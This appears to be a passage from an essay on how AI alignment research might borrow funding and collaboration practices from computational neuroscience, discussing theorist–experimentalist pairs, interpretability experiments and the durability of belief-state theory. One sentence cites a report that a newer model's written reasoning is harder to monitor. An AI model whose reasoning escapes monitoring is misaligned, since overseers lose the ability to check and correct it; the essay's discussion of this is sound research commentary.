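The CRCNS rule addressed a problem that is less serious in alignment. Brain theorists depend on other people's animals and equipment, whereas Shai and colleagues trained their own networks. The more important division in alignment may be between people inside and outside the AI companies. Outsiders can examine open models, but they usually cannot see the leading models' weights or how companies train them. Van der Weij's team had members from two of these companies. A funder copying CRCNS might do more good by requiring a partner with inside access to the leading models than by requiring one theorist and one experimentalist.

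### Placing theorists beside experimentalists

Shai and Riechers argue for keeping theory and experiment close together. Shai thinks that interpretability has been too empirical, leaving researchers unsure whether their findings apply beyond the cases they tested. Riechers says that the exchange between theory and experiment lets Simplex make progress, and that it does not do "theory for theory's sake". Simplex is a partnership between a theorist and an experimentalist, like those of Abbott and Marder or Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck.

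Theory and experiment can inform each other much faster in AI alignment than they did in neuroscience, because researchers can directly read and change what happens inside a model. Gardner and colleagues needed new probes to record enough grid cells to show that the cells' joint activity lies on a torus. Balcells and colleagues could read all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream after each of the 32 layers of one model they studied. They could then change those numbers and run the same sequence again, which is not possible with a rat. Theorists who can run such experiments themselves have less need to work alongside experimentalists.

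Theorists inside a company have the advantage of being able to study the newest models and learn about failures that outsiders hear of months later, if at all. But urgent investigations and work on monitoring tools could take up the time they need for theory, as data analysis could at Janelia. Support from a private institute partly protects Simplex from this.

### Tolerating theories that cannot yet be tested

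Some theories in alignment have to wait to be tested, as the head-direction models in neuroscience did for about two decades. Nobody can check a claim about a kind of AI model that does not exist yet. Shai and colleagues also said in 2024 that they would need new methods for cases where the correct belief states are impossible to calculate.

The history of computational mechanics supports being patient with theory. The theorem that led Shai and colleagues to expect belief states dates from 2001, long before anyone had built a transformer. If physicists had abandoned the theory because it had no use in AI, it would not have been available in 2024. But it had other uses in the meantime, and nobody had to spend money meant for alignment to sustain it.

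A 20-year wait is much harder to accept for a theory meant to make AI safe. A fruit fly's compass will be much the same in 20 years, whereas companies replace their leading models within months. Findings about these models can go out of date just as quickly. For example, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

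Some theories are more likely than others to remain useful through these changes. A description of one model's components may be useless once the company replaces the model. The belief-state theory starts from the task of prediction, so it should apply to any network that does the task well. Shai and colleagues expected it to hold for other designs, and another researcher soon found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design. The prediction about varied training may also last, because it concerns a method that companies are likely to keep using. Researchers can begin testing it on small models now.
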